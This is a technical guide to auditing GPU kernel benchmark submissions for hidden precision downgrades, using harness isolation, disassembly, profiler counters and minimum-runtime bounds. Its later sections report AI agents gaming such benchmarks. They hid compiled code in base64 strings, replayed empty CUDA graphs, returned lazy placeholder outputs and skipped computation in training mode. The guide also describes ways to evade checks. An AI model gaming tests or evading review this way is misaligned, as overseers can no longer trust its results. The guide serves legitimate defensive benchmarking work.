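The *harness* is the program that runs and scores submissions. If it loads a submission in the same process as the reference, one line in the submission can change the precision of both. For example, if the submission turns on TF32 for matrix products when it loads, an FP32 reference run afterward also uses TF32, and the two outputs agree closely. The error ratio fails too, because its trusted FP32 implementation also switches to TF32. The timing can also be wrong in either direction, depending on whether the harness measured the baseline before or after the switch.

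A safer procedure for a task that requires FP32 has five steps:

1. Run the reference and the trusted implementation in a separate process that never loads the submission, and save their outputs and run times.
2. Start a new process for the submission with a fixed set of environment variables. Remove `TORCH_ALLOW_TF32_CUBLAS_OVERRIDE` and set `NVIDIA_TF32_OVERRIDE` to 0, which, according to DeepRec's *NVIDIA TF32*, tells all NVIDIA libraries to turn TF32 off.
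3. Load the submission, then set every precision switch explicitly. Doing this earlier isn't enough, because loading a Python file runs the code in it.
4. Run the submission and read the switches back. Record any change as evidence for the verdict.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every correctness and timing run, without reloading the submission. Otherwise it could compute in FP32 during the test and in TF32 while the clock runs.

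In PyTorch 2.9 or later, steps 3 and 4 might look like this:

```python
matmul = torch.backends.cuda.matmul
conv = torch.backends.cudnn.conv
rnn = torch.backends.cudnn.rnn

for setting in (matmul, conv, rnn):
    setting.fp32_precision = "ieee"

output = submission(*inputs)

changed = any(s.fp32_precision != "ieee" for s in (matmul, conv, rnn))
```

The harness should compare each setting with the value it assigned, because the defaults can be misleading. In the PyTorch forum question *Influence of `torch.backends.cudnn.fp32_precision`*, a user found that this general setting returns "none" by default. A harness that only looked for "tf32" would treat "none" as harmless, even though convolutions use TF32 by default. PyTorch doesn't support mixing the new settings with the old `allow_tf32` flags, so if a submission uses the old flags after the harness has used the new settings, the harness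 should treat the values it reads back as unreliable.

If a submission uses `torch.matmul` and lowers precision through a global switch, resetting the switch makes the matrix product run in FP32, and the extra speed disappears. The reset has no effect on Triton's default or on C++ code that sets its own cuBLAS mode. A submission can also turn TF32 on at the start of its calculation and off again before it returns, so reading the settings afterwards shows nothing unusual. Searching the source for assignments to these settings helps detect this.

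Even a setting that reads back correctly doesn't prove which arithmetic the GPU used. A log posted in *NVIDIA_TF32_OVERRIDE=0 not disabling TF32 in cublas*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, listed the same TF32 compute type whether the variable was 0 or 1. That entry records a request to choose an algorithm, so the library may still have switched to FP32 later. Some libraries provide clearer evidence. Intel's *Compute Modes* describes a log for its math library that lists both the modes a program allowed and the one the library selected for each call.

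The harness can check its setup by running the identity probe on PyTorch's matrix product and convolution before it loads any submission. If either loses the low-order digits, something in the container or environment has left TF32 on.

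## Inspecting compiled code for low-precision instructions

Source code can leave the number format to a default, but the compiled program contains specific instructions for every operation. Reading those instructions shows which formats a kernel's arithmetic uses, even if the source has no cast or precision setting. For example, it can reveal that a Triton matrix product uses TF32 when the source doesn't name that format. It doesn't measure how much accuracy the kernel loses, and it can make an accurate kernel look as if its precision was reduced, because code that emulates higher precision also uses low-precision instructions.

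### From source to machine code

A Triton kernel passes through four intermediate forms before it becomes SASS, the machine code that an NVIDIA GPU runs. On an A100, the earlier FP32 matrix product with a plain `tl.dot(a, b)` typically becomes:

| Form | What it describes | The matrix product |
|---|---|---|
| Triton IR | Operations on whole blocks of numbers | `tt.dot ... inputPrecision = tf32` |
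| TritonGPU IR | The same operations, with the blocks divided among threads | The same attribute, with a layout for tensor cores |
| LLVM IR | The work of one thread, in a general compiler format | An embedded `mma.sync` instruction with `tf32` operands |
| PTX | NVIDIA's intermediate assembly language | `mma.sync.aligned.m16n8k8.row.col.f32.tf32.tf32.f32` |
| SASS | Machine code for one type of GPU | `HMMA.1688.F32.TF32` |

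Triton sets the precision in the first of these forms, where it writes out its TF32 default, and the later steps implement that choice. If the programmer requests "ieee", that word replaces `tf32` in the first row, and the SASS contains ordinary FP32 multiply-adds instead.

CUDA C++ code does not pass through the two Triton forms. Its data types, function calls and compiler flags determine the formats, and PTX is the first convenient place to see their combined effect. For example, the `--use_fast_math` flag adds `.approx` and `.ftz` to the names of PTX instructions.

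NVIDIA's *Parallel Thread Execution ISA Version 8.4* describes PTX as a machine-independent instruction set that translators map to specific GPUs. The translation usually keeps the number format. In a sample from NVIDIA's *CUDA Binary Utilities* (2026), the PTX instruction `add.f32` becomes the SASS instruction `FADD`, an FP32 addition. However, the H100's older FP8 instruction has FP8 types in PTX but runs on the FP16 units. If PTX and SASS differ, the tester should rely on the SASS.

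### Disassembling a kernel

NVIDIA supplies two tools. `cuobjdump` reads complete programs and libraries. `nvdisasm` reads only *cubin* files, which hold compiled GPU code, but its output is more detailed. For a CUDA submission compiled into `submission.so`, the main commands are:

```
cuobjdump -lelf submission.so              # list the cubins inside
cuobjdump -ptx submission.so               # print the PTX
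cuobjdump -sass -arch sm_80 submission.so  # print the SASS for an A100
cuobjdump -xelf all submission.so          # save the cubins as files
nvdisasm -g kernel.cubin                   # add source line numbers
nvdisasm -json kernel.cubin                # print SASS for a script to read
```

The `-g` option works only if the compiler stored line information. One file can contain several versions of a kernel for different GPUs, so the tester has to read the version for the GPU that runs the benchmark. If the file has no version for that GPU, the driver compiles the PTX when the program loads.

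Triton keeps every form in memory after it compiles a kernel:

```python
compiled = kernel[grid](a, b, c)
print(compiled.asm["ttir"])
print(compiled.asm["ptx"])
open("kernel.cubin", "wb").write(compiled.asm["cubin"])
```

A short script can then count the instructions in each function:

```python
import collections, json, subprocess

text = subprocess.check_output(["nvdisasm", "-json", "kernel.cubin"])
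_, functions = json.loads(text)
for f in functions:
    names = [i["opcode"] for i in f["sass-instructions"]]
    print(f["function-name"], collections.Counter(names))
```

### The instructions that mark each format

These instructions do ordinary arithmetic and conversions:

| Operation | PTX | SASS |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 multiply-add | `fma.rn.f32` | `FFMA`, also `FFMA2` on Blackwell |
| FP64 multiply-add | `fma.rn.f64` | `DFMA` |
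| Two FP16 multiply-adds at once | `fma.rn.f16x2` | `HFMA2` |
| Two BF16 multiply-adds at once | `fma.rn.bf16x2` | `HFMA2.BF16_V2` |
| FP32 to FP16 | `cvt.rn.f16.f32` | `F2F` or `F2FP` |
| FP32 to BF16 | `cvt.rn.bf16.f32` | `F2FP.BF16` |
| FP32 to TF32 | `cvt.rna.tf32.f32` | Varies with the GPU and compiler |
| FP16 to FP32 | `cvt.f32.f16` | `HADD2.F32` |
| BF16 to FP32 | `cvt.f32.bf16` or a shift | Usually an integer shift |

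The last two rows are easy to misread. The compiler widens an FP16 number by adding zero to it, so the conversion looks like an addition. A BF16 number has the same bits as the upper half of an FP32 number, so the compiler can widen it by shifting it 16 bits.

Tensor cores have their own instructions, which change with each GPU generation:

| Inputs | Ampere (A100), `mma.sync` | Hopper (H100), `wgmma.mma_async` | Blackwell (B200), `tcgen05.mma` |
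|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | `HMMA.16816.F32` | `HGMMA` with `.F32` | `UTCHMMA`, PTX `.kind::f16` |
| BF16 | `HMMA.16816.F32.BF16` | `HGMMA` with `.F32.BF16` | `UTCHMMA`, PTX `.kind::f16` |
| TF32 | `HMMA.1688.F32.TF32` | `HGMMA` with `.F32.TF32` | `UTCHMMA`, PTX `.kind::tf32` |
| FP8 E4M3 | None | `QGMMA` with `.F32.E4M3.E4M3` | `UTCQMMA`, PTX `.kind::f8f6f4` |
| FP64 | `DMMA` | `DMMA` | `DMMA` |

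Except for `F2FP`, the part of each SASS name before the first dot appears in the lists in NVIDIA's documentation. Those lists omit the suffixes, so the ones in these tables follow the disassembler's usual output. A scanner needs the suffixes because `HMMA` can indicate FP16, BF16 or TF32 on an A100.

On the B200, it is even harder to tell the precision from the instruction's name. NVIDIA gives `UTCHMMA` and `UTCQMMA` the same description. *Tensor Core Intrinsics*, an independent reverse-engineering of NVIDIA's software, pairs `tcgen05.mma` with `UTCHMMA`. The FP8 entry for `UTCQMMA` is an inference from the similarly named `QMMA`, which NVIDIA describes as an FP8 instruction.

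The PTX narrows down the format, but LLVM's *[NVVM][NVPTX] Add support for tcgen05.mma (PR #151949)* (2025) lists both FP16 and BF16 under `.kind::f16`. The exact input and accumulator types are in a 32-bit descriptor that the kernel passes to the instruction, so the tester has to find and decode that descriptor.

Blackwell workstation cards such as the RTX PRO 6000 lack `tcgen05.mma` and use `HMMA` for 16-bit and TF32 inputs, `QMMA` for FP8 and `OMMA` for 4-bit numbers. The H100 and B200 also support `HMMA`, so a scanner should search for every tensor-core instruction on every GPU.

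### An FP32 matrix product compiled to TF32

This simplified listing shows part of the inner loop of the Triton kernel on an A100, followed by the final store:

```
LDS  R4, [R20]
LDS  R5, [R20+0x200]
LDS  R6, [R20+0x10]
LDS  R7, [R20+0x210]
LDS  R12, [R21]
LDS  R13, [R21+0x200]
HMMA.1688.F32.TF32  R8, R4, R12, R8
...
STG.E.64  [R2.64], R8
```

The six `LDS` instructions load 32-bit numbers from the GPU's on-chip shared memory. Registers R4 to R7 receive numbers from the first matrix, and R12 and R13 receive numbers from the second. R8 to R11 hold four running sums.

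`HMMA` multiplies the inputs and adds the products to the running sums. The digits 1688 mean it multiplies a 16 by 8 block by an 8 by 8 block. `F32` is the format of the running sums, and `TF32` is the format of the inputs. `STG` then writes two of the finished sums to memory as FP32 numbers.

The suffix `.TF32` is the only sign of the downgrade. The loads and stores move full 32-bit numbers, and the kernel has no conversion instruction, so the tensor core truncates each input. Running `cvt.rna.tf32.f32` first would round the inputs instead, which is far more accurate in long sums of positive numbers.

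One `HMMA.1688` does 1,024 multiply-adds for a group of 32 threads, while one `FFMA` does 32. A compliant version of this loop would therefore have 32 `FFMA` instructions in place of each `HMMA`. The tester can compile the kernel again with `input_precision="ieee"` and compare the two listings.

### How to read the evidence

An instruction in the compiled file may never run. A kernel can have one branch for large matrices and another for small ones, and a library can include hundreds of kernels that the submission never launches. `nvdisasm -cfg` draws the possible paths through a kernel, which shows whether an `HMMA` is in the main loop. Profiler counters can confirm whether it ran. Finding `FFMA` doesn't prove that a kernel kept full precision, because a kernel with a downgraded matrix product may still use it to add a bias or apply a scale factor.

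Some instructions do a different job from the one their names suggest. Compilers often use `HFMA2` to put a constant into a register:

```
HFMA2.MMA  R5, -RZ, RZ, 1.875, 0
```

RZ is a register that always holds zero, so this instruction only places the FP16 numbers 1.875 and 0 side by side in R5. Their combined 32 bits encode the FP32 number 1.0. A scanner that counts every `HFMA2` as half-precision arithmetic would flag kernels that compute entirely in FP32. The scanner should ignore an `HFMA2` whose first two inputs are both RZ.

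The task may also require a conversion, like the final one in the earlier normalization kernel with a BF16 output. In the SASS of that kernel's faulty version, each square is converted to BF16 and shifted before it reaches `FADD`. The compiler normally keeps these steps because removing them would change the result. The `-plr` option of `nvdisasm` marks where the kernel sets and uses each register, which helps the tester trace the value.

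A kernel can reduce precision without using conversion instructions. A bitwise AND with the constant `0xffffe000` clears the last 13 bits of an FP32 number, which truncates it to TF32. Copying only the upper half of an FP32 number to memory truncates it to BF16. Both are integer operations, so they wouldn't appear in a list of floating-point instructions.

The accumulator's precision needs a separate check. On an A100, `HMMA.16816.F32` and `HMMA.16816.F16` both multiply FP16 inputs, but the second keeps the running sum in FP16. If the task declares FP16 inputs and an FP32 accumulator, only the second violates the plan.

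Even the `.F32` suffix describes only the sum inside that instruction. NVIDIA's *CUBLAS Library* explains that some matrix products split a long sum into chunks and add the partial sums afterwards. If the output format is FP16, the partial sums can overflow in this last step even though the kernel computed each one in FP32. The setting `CUBLAS_MATH_DISALLOW_REDUCED_PRECISION_REDUCTION` controls this behaviour. The suffix also doesn't show how many digits the hardware keeps while it aligns products, so the tester still needs the earlier accumulator probe.

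### Precision emulation

The hardest false alarm comes from precision emulation, which splits each number into a rounded part and a remainder. Suppose a kernel has to square a = 1 + 2^-12, or 1.000244140625. TF32 can't hold this number, but it can hold both of these pieces:

- high part: 1
- low part: 2^-12

A plain TF32 product uses only the high part and returns 1, an error of about 0.0005. The three-pass method does three TF32 multiplications and adds the results:

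1 × 1 + 1 × 2^-12 + 2^-12 × 1 = 1 + 2^-11 = 1.00048828125

The method skips the product of the two low parts, so its answer is 2^-24 below the exact square. FP32 rounds the exact square to 1.00048828125, which is also the method's answer. In general, the skipped product is at most about 2^-22 of the result. Two TF32 numbers can also miss the last bit of an FP32 input, so the method comes close to FP32 accuracy but doesn't always match it.

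Another method, BF16x9, splits each FP32 number into three BF16 numbers. NVIDIA shows that the split, a = a₀ + 2^-8 a₁ + 2^-16 a₂, loses no information. Multiplying two such numbers takes nine BF16 products, so the method is faster than native FP32 only if the GPU's BF16 rate is more than nine times its FP32 rate. The Rubin GPU described earlier has a BF16 rate of 4,000 trillion operations per second. Dividing that by nine gives 444 trillion, close to the 400 trillion that NVIDIA lists for emulated FP32.

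The *Ozaki scheme* multiplies matrices with FP64 accuracy using low-precision arithmetic. Mukunoki (2025), in *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic*, traces it to a 2012 method that used formats such as FP16; later versions use integers. cuBLAS scales each row of the first matrix and each column of the second by a power of two, then splits the numbers into 8-bit slices. Tensor cores multiply the slices, and cuBLAS combines the results. A number with 55 significand bits and a sign needs seven slices, and the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of slices. A newer version, Ozaki II, calculates the integer product's remainders for several small divisors and reconstructs the product from them.

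| Method | Accuracy | What the listing shows | Library support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-pass TF32 | Close to FP32 | TF32 tensor-core instructions | Triton, as `tf32x3` |
| BF16x9 | FP32 | BF16 tensor-core instructions | cuBLAS since CUDA 12.9, on data-centre Blackwell GPUs |
| Ozaki I | FP64 | Mostly 8-bit integer tensor-core instructions | cuBLAS since CUDA 13.0 Update 2, on Ampere and newer GPUs |
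| Ozaki II | FP64 | Low-precision tensor-core instructions | cuBLAS since CUDA 13.4, on Ampere and newer GPUs |

NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Update 1* gives a peak of 212 trillion operations per second for emulated FP64 on Rubin GPUs, over six times the native rate quoted earlier. An agent working on an FP64 task therefore has a strong legitimate reason to use low-precision instructions. Emulation was opt-in when Bayraktar (2025) presented NVIDIA's plan to make it the default after enough use. Environment variables can already turn it on without any change to a program's code.

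Code can also emulate FP64 without low-precision tensor-core instructions. NVIDIA's *Emulation and Mixed Precision in cuEST* describes a calculation that replaces each FP64 number with a pair of FP32 numbers, which gives roughly 47 bits of precision, compared with 53 for FP64. A listing would show FP32 arithmetic in an FP64 task, and whether that is acceptable depends on the accuracy the task requires.

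### The output test that settles the case

A kernel that uses the three-pass emulation method subtracts each rounded input from the original, rounds the remainder and runs three tensor-core instructions for the same block. Finding this pattern in the SASS doesn't establish that the result is accurate, because the kernel may keep too few pieces of each input. For example, PyTorch's "high" setting allows a method that represents each input as two BF16 numbers, which together hold about 16 significant bits.

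The usual identity probe can't expose that shortage, because two BF16 numbers hold 1 + 2^-12 exactly. A better test value is 1 + 2^-12 + 2^-21:

| Method | Result of multiplying by 1 |
|---|---|
| FP32, BF16x9 or three-pass TF32 | 1 + 2^-12 + 2^-21 |
| Two BF16 pieces | 1 + 2^-12 |
| Plain TF32 or BF16 | 1 |

The error ratio from the float64 comparison, measured on inputs of both signs, determines whether the kernel has FP32 accuracy. It does if its error is similar to or smaller than that of native FP32, whichever instructions it uses.

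For normally distributed inputs, rounding to two BF16 pieces leaves about 16.5 effective bits. The resulting error is about 15 times that of a plain FP32 loop for sums of 256 terms but about 4 times for sums of 4,096, so the two are easier to tell apart on short sums. Two TF32 pieces would allow about 22 bits, so in the three-pass method the additions usually cause more error than the splitting.

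NVIDIA's *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS* reports such a comparison on real data. The test used ecTrans, a library for weather forecasting, and repeated a forward and backward transformation 1,000 times. Errors with BF16x9 were no larger than with native FP32, and the matrix products ran 2.4 times as fast. Errors with TF32 were too large to fit on the plots of wind velocity. Both methods run on tensor cores, but only the TF32 version is a downgrade.

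FP64 tasks need a reference more precise than float64, which has rounding errors of its own. They also need inputs whose values vary widely in magnitude. In an Ozaki kernel, all the numbers in a row share one scale factor, so a small number next to a very large one can lose most of its digits. This explains the enormous errors Demmel and colleagues measured for one such kernel.

By default, cuBLAS guards against this loss. It calculates how many bits the inputs need and switches to native FP64 if they need too many. But a program can fix the number of bits itself. In NVIDIA's tests on Quantum Espresso, which simulates materials, the automatic setting made the whole calculation 1.5 times as fast. Fixing the significand at 39 bits made it nearly three times as fast, and the results agreed to 12 decimal digits. That may be enough for the application, but 39 bits is less than FP64 precision.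 An agent that chose this setting for a strict FP64 task would have downgraded the precision, even though the listing might show the same instructions as an accurate version.

If the task requires native FP32 operations, accurate results aren't enough to show that the code complies. NVIDIA warns that emulation doesn't comply with the IEEE 754 standard and may handle infinities and signed zeros differently. For example, splitting an infinite input leaves a remainder of infinity minus infinity, which is NaN. cuBLAS can handle such inputs with extra steps, but a program may turn those steps off for speed. A tester can therefore include a separate test with infinite inputs if the task requires standard behaviour.

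### Code that the inspector may not see

A submission that calls `torch.matmul` contains no matrix kernel of its own to disassemble. The arithmetic is in cuBLAS, which NVIDIA distributes only as compiled code. `cuobjdump` can print the library's SASS, but the library contains many kernels, and one is selected at run time. The listing is useful only if the tester knows which kernel ran, for example from its name in a profiler.

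NVIDIA also keeps much of its machine code specification unpublished. Hayes, Hua and colleagues reverse-engineered the encodings for several GPU generations in *Decoding CUDA Binary*. A tester can read the instructions with `nvdisasm`, but determining their exact rounding behaviour may require experiments like the tensor-core probes described earlier.

Kernels compiled at run time don't exist as machine code when the submission arrives. Triton compiles a kernel when the program first calls it, and may compile several versions for different data types or block sizes, so the tester has to run the submission on every input shape in the benchmark and save each version. If a program supplies only PTX, the tester can compile it for the benchmark's GPU with NVIDIA's assembler, `ptxas`, and inspect the result. This also works for CUDA code that writes PTX at run time, if the harness captures the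 PTX.

Lin and colleagues found that agents had also submitted compiled GPU programs, stored as long text strings and loaded during the run, which bypassed the review of the source code. These submissions didn't use PyTorch. `cuobjdump` may find nothing in such a file because the compiled code is stored as encoded text.

A scanner can search for strings that begin with `f0VMR`. The strings held cubins encoded in base64, which writes binary data as letters and digits. Cubins are ELF files, which all start with the same bytes, so their base64 encoding always starts with `f0VMR`. But an agent can hide this marker by compressing the data or splitting the string. A tester can find the code more reliably by intercepting the functions that load GPU code, such as `cuModuleLoadData`, and saving whatever the program passes to them. The tester can then disassemble the saved file like any other cubin.

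CUDA has several ways to load a program, so a benchmark that intercepts only one function might miss a submission that calls the driver through a different route. The benchmark can avoid this problem if it bans precompiled code and itself builds every submission from source. The ban is a minor restriction, because an agent that can produce a cubin can normally supply the source too.

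## Run-time evidence: profiler counters and speeds beyond the FP32 limit

A listing of compiled code shows which instructions a kernel contains, but not which of them run or how often. A profiler counts the instructions the GPU executes when the kernel runs. A tester can also check the measured run time. If it is too short for the GPU's FP32 units to have done the expected arithmetic, the kernel used other units, did less arithmetic, or ran longer than the timer recorded.

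### What a profiler can count

NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Compute, loads its own libraries into the running program and intercepts each kernel launch. The *Profiling Guide* explains that some measurements come from hardware counters, while others require *instrumentation*, in which the profiler patches counting code into the kernel. Patching slows the kernel down, so the profiler collects these counts in separate runs and restores the GPU's memory before each one.

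| Evidence | Metric |
|---|---|
| Name of the kernel | `launch__kernel_name` |
| FP32 multiply-adds | `smsp__sass_thread_inst_executed_op_ffma_pred_on.sum` |
| FP16 multiply-adds outside tensor cores | `smsp__sass_thread_inst_executed_op_hfma_pred_on.sum` |
| Tensor-core operations on TF32 inputs | `sm__ops_path_tensor_src_tf32_dst_fp32.sum` |
| Every instruction, with its suffixes | `sass__inst_executed_per_opcode_with_modifier_all` |
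| Bytes read from and written to GPU memory | `dram__bytes_read.sum`, `dram__bytes_write.sum` |

This command collects four of them:

```
ncu --metrics launch__kernel_name,dram__bytes_read.sum,\
dram__bytes_write.sum,sass__inst_executed_per_opcode_with_modifier_all \
    --print-metric-instances values python run_submission.py
```

The available metrics depend on the GPU and the profiler version, and `ncu --query-metrics` lists them. In *Tensor Core Flops*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user couldn't find the tensor-core operation counters in version 2025.2.1. A reply listed the counters from version 2025.3.0, which has separate ones for FP16, BF16 and TF32 inputs. An older counter that NVIDIA recommended, `sm__inst_executed_pipe_tensor_op_hmma.sum`, shows only that a kernel used tensor cores.

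The profiler can't provide instruction counts when it measures a CUDA graph (a recorded sequence of launches) as a single unit. When it reruns the whole program to measure a range of launches, it omits the counts for kernels compiled at run time, which would include Triton kernels. The tester should therefore profile each launch separately.

### Comparing the counts with the work

Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes 4,096³, or 68.7 billion, multiply-adds. If a kernel uses ordinary FP32 instructions, the FP32 counter should show about 68.7 billion. If the kernel uses TF32 instead, the FP32 counter stays near zero and the TF32 counter shows about 137 billion, because the TF32 counter counts each multiplication and addition separately. The low FP32 count is useful evidence even if the tester doesn't recognize the instructions used instead.

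A few FP16 instructions are weak evidence of reduced-precision arithmetic, because compilers also use `HFMA2` to load constants. The count has to be large enough to account for a substantial part of the work.

The relative counts of different instructions can also mislead. In *Why my kernel only show in some Roofline graph*, quan.luo.101 profiled an FP16 matrix product on NVIDIA's Jetson Thor. The kernel appeared in the profiler's FP32 performance chart but not in its half-precision chart. It had executed 524,288 `FFMA` instructions, which do FP32 arithmetic, and only 65,536 `UTCHMMA` tensor-core instructions. But one `UTCHMMA` can do hundreds of thousands of multiply-adds, while one `FFMA` does 32. If each `UTCHMMA` did 524,288 multiply-adds, for example, the tensor cores did about 2,000 times as much arithmetic as the `FFMA` instructions.

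In the same thread, a tensor-core counter showed that the inputs were FP16 and the running sums were FP32. Such a counter is useful on the newest GPUs, where the instruction name `UTCHMMA` in the disassembly doesn't reveal the input format.

Counters for the GPU's *pipelines*, the units that execute particular groups of instructions, are harder to interpret. The A100 has a separate FP16 pipeline, but on the later GA10x chips the FP32 pipeline also handles FP16, so a busy FP32 pipeline doesn't rule out half-precision arithmetic. Nsight Compute also lists separate "tensor" and "tc" pipelines. `UTCHMMA` belongs to "tc", so a tester who monitors pipelines should include both.

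Tensor-core counts include operations on padding. Multiplying one row by a 5,120 by 6,912 matrix takes 71 million operations, but a kernel that works on blocks of 64 rows executes 4.5 billion. Comparing the count with the expected work is therefore most reliable when the matrix dimensions are multiples of the block size. AMD's *Pipeline metrics* explains that AMD's counters similarly include every issued instruction, even those for which no thread was active.

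### Names of library kernels

When a submission calls cuBLAS, the kernel's name often shows the format. `sgemm` usually means an FP32 matrix product, and `s1688gemm` usually means one that uses TF32 tensor cores. The `s` in `s1688gemm` stands for single-precision running sums, and 1688 is the block size, as in the machine instruction `HMMA.1688`. Some newer kernel names contain `tf32`.

Kernel names are only a clue to precision, because NVIDIA can change them between releases and the author of a custom kernel can choose any name. An agent could call a TF32 kernel `fp32_matmul`, but the name wouldn't change the kernel's instruction counts.

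A record of launches can also show that a kernel never ran. In *DR. KERNEL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write Triton kernels and recorded each one that its programs launched, because some programs defined a kernel but never called it. One also skipped the real computation whenever PyTorch was in its default training mode. Liu and colleagues count a submission as incorrect if it launches no Triton kernel in either training or evaluation mode. A tester could use the same record to choose which kernels to examine for reduced precision.

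### Memory traffic that is too small

Memory counters can reveal numbers stored in a shorter format. Suppose a submission runs two kernels, and the first writes a 16,384 by 16,384 matrix for the second to read. The matrix takes 1.07 gigabytes in FP32 and 0.54 gigabytes in FP16. If the counters show that the first kernel wrote only 0.54 gigabytes, it probably stored the matrix in a 16-bit format.

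A submission can also convert its weights to FP16 when it loads, before timing starts. The timed kernel then reads 34 megabytes for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix instead of 67. Profiling the timed calls reveals the smaller reads, even if the tester never saw the conversion. Memory counters can't detect a switch to TF32 because it saves no memory.

Low memory traffic can also have causes other than reduced precision. A fused kernel may keep intermediate results on the chip instead of writing them to memory, so the only firm minimum is the traffic needed to read the inputs and write the outputs. Some of the output can remain in the GPU's cache after the kernel ends, so the test works best with matrices much larger than the cache. NVIDIA warns that other GPU activity, such as driving a display, can distort the counts for small kernels.

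The expected number of bytes also has to be right. In *Why the Compute Throughput's value is different from the actual Performance*, a forum user multiplied two 224-by-224 matrices and calculated that the inputs and output took up 294 kilobytes in total, but the profiler reported only 225 kilobytes of reads. The two inputs take up only 196 kilobytes, and a matrix product doesn't normally have to read its output, so this isn't necessarily a discrepancy.

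### The shortest possible run time

A kernel can't do arithmetic faster than the GPU's peak rate or move data faster than its memory bandwidth. Since the GPU can do both at once, the larger of the two times sets the limit:

minimum time = max(operations / peak rate, bytes / bandwidth)

NVIDIA lists 67 trillion FP32 operations per second for the H100 SXM and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix product:

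- **Arithmetic:** 2 × 4,096³ = 1.37 × 10^11 operations, which take 2.05 milliseconds.
- **Memory:** three FP32 matrices take up 201 megabytes, which take 0.06 milliseconds to move.

The minimum is therefore 2.05 milliseconds. A kernel that finishes in 0.4 milliseconds would have to do 344 trillion operations per second, five times the FP32 peak, so it can't have done the standard calculation on the FP32 units alone.

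The tensor-core limits show what else could explain the time. NVIDIA lists 989 trillion operations per second for TF32, but Spheron's *nvidia h100 specs* labels this as the rate with sparsity, a feature that skips numbers known to be zero. Ordinary matrices get half of that. Dividing the rates by the number of passes gives a limit for each form of precision emulation:

| Method on an H100 | Peak rate, trillion operations per second | Minimum time |
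|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FP32 | 67 | 2.05 ms |
| Nine BF16 products for each FP32 product | 110 | 1.25 ms |
| Three TF32 products | 165 | 0.83 ms |
| Three FP16 products | 330 | 0.42 ms |
| Plain TF32 | 495 | 0.28 ms |
| Plain FP16 or BF16 | 989 | 0.14 ms |

For an ordinary matrix product, a time of 0.4 milliseconds is shorter than the minimum for every emulation method in the table, though only slightly for the method that uses three FP16 products. A time of 1 millisecond would be compatible with accurate emulation on TF32 tensor cores.

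The limit also depends on the clock speed. An H100 has 16,896 FP32 units, and each can do one multiply-add per clock cycle, so 67 trillion operations per second correspond to a clock of 1.98 gigahertz. If a benchmark locks the clock at 1.5 gigahertz, the minimum run time rises to 2.7 milliseconds and the test becomes stricter. The tester should use the clock speed of the run, or the maximum if the clock isn't locked. Timings taken with the profiler attached are unsuitable because it changes the clock by default and adds overhead.

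A slow run doesn't prove that a kernel uses full FP32 precision. A TF32 kernel that reaches less than 14% of its peak rate takes longer than 2.05 milliseconds, so the speed test doesn't detect it.

The arithmetic limit also can't reveal reduced precision in kernels that mostly wait for memory. On an H100, these kernels do fewer than 20 operations per byte moved, which is the ratio of peak FP32 throughput to peak memory bandwidth. Adding two vectors of 100 million FP32 numbers moves 1.2 gigabytes and takes at least 0.36 milliseconds, but the additions need less than 0.01 milliseconds. Doing only the additions in FP16 would make no noticeable difference to the run time.

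### Fast runs without a downgrade

Some algorithms need fewer multiplications than the standard method. Strassen's algorithm divides each matrix into four blocks and multiplies them with seven block products instead of eight, which lowers the multiplication time from 2.05 milliseconds to 1.79. But it also needs 18 block additions. If each of these goes through the H100's memory, they take 0.27 milliseconds, slightly more than the time saved. Even if the algorithm kept dividing the blocks down to single numbers, the multiplications alone would take 0.41 milliseconds, so it can't explain a run of 0.4 milliseconds.

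Exceeding the FP32 limit is weaker evidence of reduced precision for convolutions. For a 3 by 3 filter, Winograd's method computes a 2 by 2 patch of outputs with 16 multiplications instead of 36, or a 4 by 4 patch with 36 instead of 144. An FP32 convolution could thus approach a quarter of the usual minimum time, although the extra additions reduce the gain.

A kernel can also skip work the task doesn't require. Multiplying two upper triangular matrices, which contain only zeros below the diagonal, needs about a sixth of the multiplications of a general matrix product, so an FP32 kernel could finish it in 0.34 milliseconds. If a task returns only the sum of each row of a product, the kernel can add up the columns of the second matrix and multiply the first matrix by the resulting vector, which takes thousands of times less arithmetic.

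Other fast runs come from timing errors or cheating. GPUs run kernels in the background, so a timer that doesn't wait for the kernel to finish may measure only the launch. Lin and colleagues found a submission that recorded its work in a CUDA graph, but one kernel ended up outside the recording. That kernel ran once and filled in the correct output. The timed runs then replayed an empty graph, which took almost no time. Other submissions returned a placeholder object that did the calculation only when the correctness test compared it with the reference.

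Repeated runs on the same inputs can also exceed the speed limit set by memory bandwidth, because the data may still be in the GPU's cache. Lin and colleagues prevent this by overwriting a 256-megabyte buffer before each timed run and giving the kernel a fresh copy of its inputs. They run 10 warm-up iterations and then average three trials of 50 timed iterations on a B200 with its clock locked at 1.5 gigahertz.

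The profiler's counters can separate most of these explanations. For the 4,096 by 4,096 product, they should show roughly:

| Explanation for the short run time | FP32 multiply-adds | Tensor-core operations |
|---|---|---|
| TF32 downgrade | few | 137 billion |
| Emulation with three TF32 products | few | 412 billion |
| Triangular matrices, computed in FP32 | 11 billion | none |
| Stored output or empty graph | almost none | almost none |
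| Timer stopped too early | 69 billion | none |

The profile has to cover the same calls as the timer. If a submission returns a cached output during timing, a profile of the correctness test alone would look normal.

### Run times below the limit in SOL-ExecBench

Lin and colleagues calculate a minimum time for every problem in SOL-ExecBench. Their tool, SOLAR, traces the PyTorch reference program, converts each operation into a standard index notation, and counts the arithmetic and the bytes a fully fused kernel would have to move. It then applies the formula above with the GPU's peak rates. If SOLAR has no conversion for an operation, a language model writes one and checks it against PyTorch's output.

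A submission's score depends on this limit:

score = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL))

Here T_k is the submission's run time, T_b is a baseline's, and T_SOL is the calculated minimum. A submission that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the minimum scores 1. With a minimum of 50 microseconds and a baseline of 100, a submission that took 40 would score 1.25, which should be impossible.

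Lin and colleagues audit such a run instead of rejecting it automatically. They review the calculated limit and inspect the submission for reward hacking. Reviewing the limit is sensible because SOLAR calculates it from the shapes of the inputs, not their values. It would give triangular matrices the same limit as full ones, and a correct kernel could beat it. Overheating and power caps can put the minimum run time out of reach, but they don't cause false alarms because they only slow kernels down.

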